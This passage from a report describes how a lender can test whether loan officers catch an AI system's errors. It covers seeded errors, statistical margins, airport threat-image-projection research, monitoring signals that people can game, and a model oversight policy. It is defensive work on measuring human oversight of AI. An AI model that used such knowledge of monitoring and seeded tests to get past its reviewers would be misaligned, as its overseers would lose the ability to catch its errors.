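where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The same 60% result is more informative with more seeds:

| Seeds caught | 95% interval for the catch rate |
|---|---|
| 15 of 25 | 41% to 77% |
| 30 of 50 | 46% to 72% |
| 60 of 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 240 of 400 | 55% to 65% |

If the lender wants officers to review every application, the officers need to catch more than 48% of the AI's errors. That is the break-even point when the AI is wrong in 4% of cases and officers overturn 2% of its right answers. If officers catch 60 of 100 errors in a test, the lender can barely conclude that their catch rate is above 48%. Catching 30 of 50 wouldn't support that conclusion, even though the rate is the same, because the sample is smaller.

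The conclusion also depends on the 2% false override rate, *f*. The required catch rate is 24 times *f*, so a small error in *f* changes it substantially. Officers with these rates would overturn 432 recommendations a month. If a panel rereads a random 100 of those and finds that 44 were wrong to overturn, the false override rate is about 2%, but could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 2.4%. At 2.4%, the officers would need to catch 58% of errors, and the test would no longer show that they do. The 100 rereadings take 50 hours at 30 minutes each. The lender may benefit more from adding rereadings than from adding seeds.

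Even a large test can give misleading results if the mix of seeds differs from the AI's real errors. Suppose the 100 seeds were 50 misread incomes, of which officers caught 40, and 50 overlooked letters, of which they caught 20. If overlooked letters make up 80% of the AI's real errors, the catch rate in real work is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%, and the review only breaks even. The lender should match the mix of seeds to the AI's known errors or weight the results as above.

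### The precedent in airport security

Airports have used a similar method for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scan of a real passenger's bag. It typically does this for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the scan again without it. Under EU rules, screeners whose scores fall below a minimum must take further training.

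The main evidence comes from *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, in which Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million projected images seen by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. They first tested how well the scores distinguish good screeners from poor ones. They measured this as reliability, the share of the variation in scores, from 0 to 1, that reflects real differences between screeners rather than chance. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. Where scores have consequences for individuals, they recommend at least 0.8, which took an average of 214 images. In the last six months of the study, reaching even 0.7 took 189 images, probably because most screeners were by then scoring too high for the results to separate them.

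They then compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between screeners, had nearly 50% higher odds of catching the real item. Screeners caught 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected threats. The catch rate on seeded errors is therefore a reasonable way to compare reviewers or months, but it probably overestimates the share of real errors people catch. All the screeners in the study worked with projected images, so it can't show whether the images make people more vigilant.

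If the lender's seven officers share 100 seeds a month, each sees about 14 and would need 15 months to collect 214. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) likewise recommends pooling data, using a large and representative library of threats, and allowing for the difficulty of each image. The lender should use monthly results to judge the oversight arrangement, and use individual officers' results only for training.

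### Recognisable seeds and inflated error rates

One objection to planting test errors is that reviewers learn to spot the planted errors instead of real ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 airport X-ray images with threats digitally inserted. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visual flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This rose to 65% when the item was projected onto loose objects in a tray and fell to 8% when it was projected inside a bag.

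The flaws seem to matter less than those percentages suggest. *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025) reports a later experiment in which 83 other screeners searched the same images. Threats lying at an unnatural angle were easier to find, but the researchers estimated that removing this flaw would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

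Fictional loan files could be easier to recognise than fictional guns, because a whole applicant has to be convincing. The lender can check by asking officers, at the end of some sessions, which applications they thought were seeds. If they pick out 40% of the seeds and only 5% of the real files, the seeds need to be more convincing. Seeds can also become familiar, since officers talk to one another. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least a tenth of its images every year, and the researchers advise replacing the easiest ones when the average score approaches 90%.

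Seeding also makes errors more common, and people find common errors more easily than rare ones. The change is slight at the lender, where adding 100 seeds to 10,000 applications raises the share of wrong recommendations from 4% to about 5%. If the AI were wrong in only 0.1% of cases, the same 100 seeds would make errors 11 times as common, and the measured catch rate would apply only to the queue with seeds in it. Airports treat the higher frequency as a benefit because projected threats are meant partly to keep screeners looking. The lender can get the same benefit by seeding errors permanently, but if it stops after a month, it can't assume that the catch rate will stay the same.

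The objection is stronger before launch. A practice queue with 100 errors among 500 applications takes 42 hours at five minutes a file, but errors are five times as common in it as in real work. Matching the real error rate would take 2,500 applications and 208 hours. A sensible compromise is to use the short test to reject bad arrangements, because officers who miss errors when they are common will probably miss more when they are rare. Errors seeded into live work can then be used to measure the arrangements that pass.

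A third problem is that seeded errors, however realistic, only measure detection of the kinds somebody thought to seed (*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, 2026). To find other kinds, the lender needs experienced officers to decide a random sample of ordinary applications afresh, including those that the AI decided alone. If they reread 500 high-confidence applications and find nine errors, the AI's error rate in that group is somewhere between about 1% and 3.4%. The work takes 250 hours, or about 21 hours a month over a year, which is a reasonable amount of time to spend learning about a fault that nobody had imagined.

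### Signals from everyday work

Between tests, the lender can monitor data that its software already collects. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests comparing the median review time with the time available for the decision, and checking decision records for missing fields. These checks are better at detecting careless reviews than at confirming careful ones. An officer who decides in two seconds can't have read the file properly, but one who takes five minutes may have spent that time on something else.

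| Signal | Warning sign | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Many decisions faster than anyone could read the file | Officers leave files open while they do something else |
| Decisions made without opening the file | Any, if the policy requires officers to read it | Officers open every document and close it again |
| Judgements recorded before seeing the AI's answer | Officers almost never disagree with the AI | Officers guess what the AI will recommend and enter that |
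| Outcomes of appeals | Many appeals succeed | Managers make appealing difficult, or reject appeals to improve the figures |

Appeals are also a biased sample, since applicants who received a loan by mistake have no reason to complain.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), NIST's main publication on the subject, describes these difficulties more than it resolves them. For the report, NIST held three workshops and reviewed 87 papers. Participants mentioned Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being informative once people are under pressure to improve it, and the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to find. Time per case is a measure vulnerable to both problems.

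The report makes "human factors" one of six categories of monitoring and defines it as measuring interactions between people and the system. It lists several gaps: too little research on how people and AI systems influence each other, little understanding of how users change their behaviour over time, and little analysis of the usage data that organisations collect. Human factors came up proportionally more often in the workshops than in the papers, which Rao and colleagues say may mean that researchers have neglected the subject. Asking users is also difficult. One participant warned that people ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy.

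The report does not set a catch rate or recommend a particular test of reviewers. NIST (2026) lists how often to monitor, and how to balance automated and human-validated checks, as open questions, so the lender has to choose its own schedule. Monthly seeded test cases are practical, since 100 five-minute reviews take about eight hours of officers' time.

### Finding where the review broke down

If the catch rate is low, the lender still has to find out why. The EDPS, drawing on work by Sterz and colleagues, gives four necessary conditions for effective oversight. The system must provide a means to intervene, and the operator must have the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and "fitting intentions", such as a commitment to fair decisions. After a poor test result, the lender can check which of these conditions, if any, is unmet. Checking them cannot replace the test,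 because a lender could meet all four and still miss most errors. The EDPS also recommends regular external audits of how far operators depend on the system, and describes a proposal by Laux under which organisations would share the results of their oversight tests.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* breaks the process down further. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a repeating loop in which people monitor the system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. Monitoring fails if the relevant information is unavailable, if nobody notices it or if somebody misinterprets it. Intervention fails if the person is unable or unwilling to act, or if no workable action exists. The lender can go through its missed seeds with the officers and sort them by the point of failure:

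| Point of failure | Example | Likely response |
|---|---|---|
| Information unavailable | The creditor's letter was not on the screen | Change the screen |
| Information unnoticed | The letter was there, but the officer had 40 seconds | Allow more time, or review fewer files |
| Information misinterpreted | The officer read an irregular income as a low one | Train officers on such files |
| Unwilling to act | The officer saw the conflict but feared criticism for overriding | Change the incentives, or have a second officer settle disagreements |
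| No workable action | The refusal letter had already gone out | Hold letters until the review is complete |

Gaube and colleagues also provide a template for documenting who oversees what. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found a risk that two overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. They acknowledge that how to evaluate oversight is still an open problem, and a completed template doesn't show that anybody catches errors.

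### What should follow a failed test

The lender should set the pass mark before it sees the results. The review passes if the whole interval for the catch rate lies above the break-even point, and fails if the whole interval lies below it. If the interval includes the break-even point, the result is inconclusive, and the lender should gather more seeds and not count the review as a safeguard in the meantime. It should also combine results over time instead of repeating the test until the officers pass. Officers whose true catch rate is exactly 48% have about a 3% chance of passing any one test of 100 seeds by luck, but nearly a 30% chance of passing at least once in 12 monthly attempts.

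A failed test means that past decisions may also be wrong. If officers missed 70% of the seeded cases in which a letter contradicted the credit record, they probably made the same mistake on real applications. The lender should find refused applications that included such letters and reopen them before it redesigns the oversight.

If officers were rushing, the natural first change is to give them more time. The lender can test this easily by giving half of the officers fewer files and comparing the two groups. If officers had enough time and still deferred to the AI, the lender should change how they use it, for example by hiding its recommendation until they have decided. Each change needs a new test, because a change that helps officers catch more errors can easily lead them to override more correct recommendations.

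If the failures are concentrated in one group, such as self-employed applicants, the lender could stop using the AI for that group and have officers decide those applications. In Gaube and colleagues' hospital example, a committee limits the AI to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor.

As a last resort, the lender should withdraw either the review or the AI. It should withdraw the review if the AI alone makes fewer harmful errors than the AI with a reviewer, and the law allows the AI to decide alone. It should withdraw the AI if the AI's errors are unacceptable without a working review. Keeping both after repeated failures would be the worst choice, because applicants and regulators would still believe the review works when the lender knows it doesn't.

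### The lender's clause

> Before we rely on a review, and whenever the AI, the screen or the workload changes, we test it on old applications for which two experienced officers have agreed on the right answers. Each month we also place about 100 seeded errors in the live queue, in the same mix as the AI's known errors, including wrong approvals, wrong refusals and missing warnings. No seeded case may affect a real applicant or reach anyone outside the company. Officers know that we seed errors, learn the right answer after each one, and are not penalised for missing them. A panel rereads random samples of overrides, confirmed recommendations and applications that the AI decided alone. We report the catch rate and the false override rate together, with their margins of error, and never treat the override rate as evidence of quality. We count a review as a safeguard only while the whole 95%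 interval for its catch rate is above the break-even point. When a review fails, we reopen past decisions of the kind that officers missed, find the cause, and change the time allowed, the training or the way the review is arranged before testing again. If it fails again, the head of credit restricts or withdraws the AI, or ends the review if the law allows this and the AI does less harm alone. We publish the results every year.
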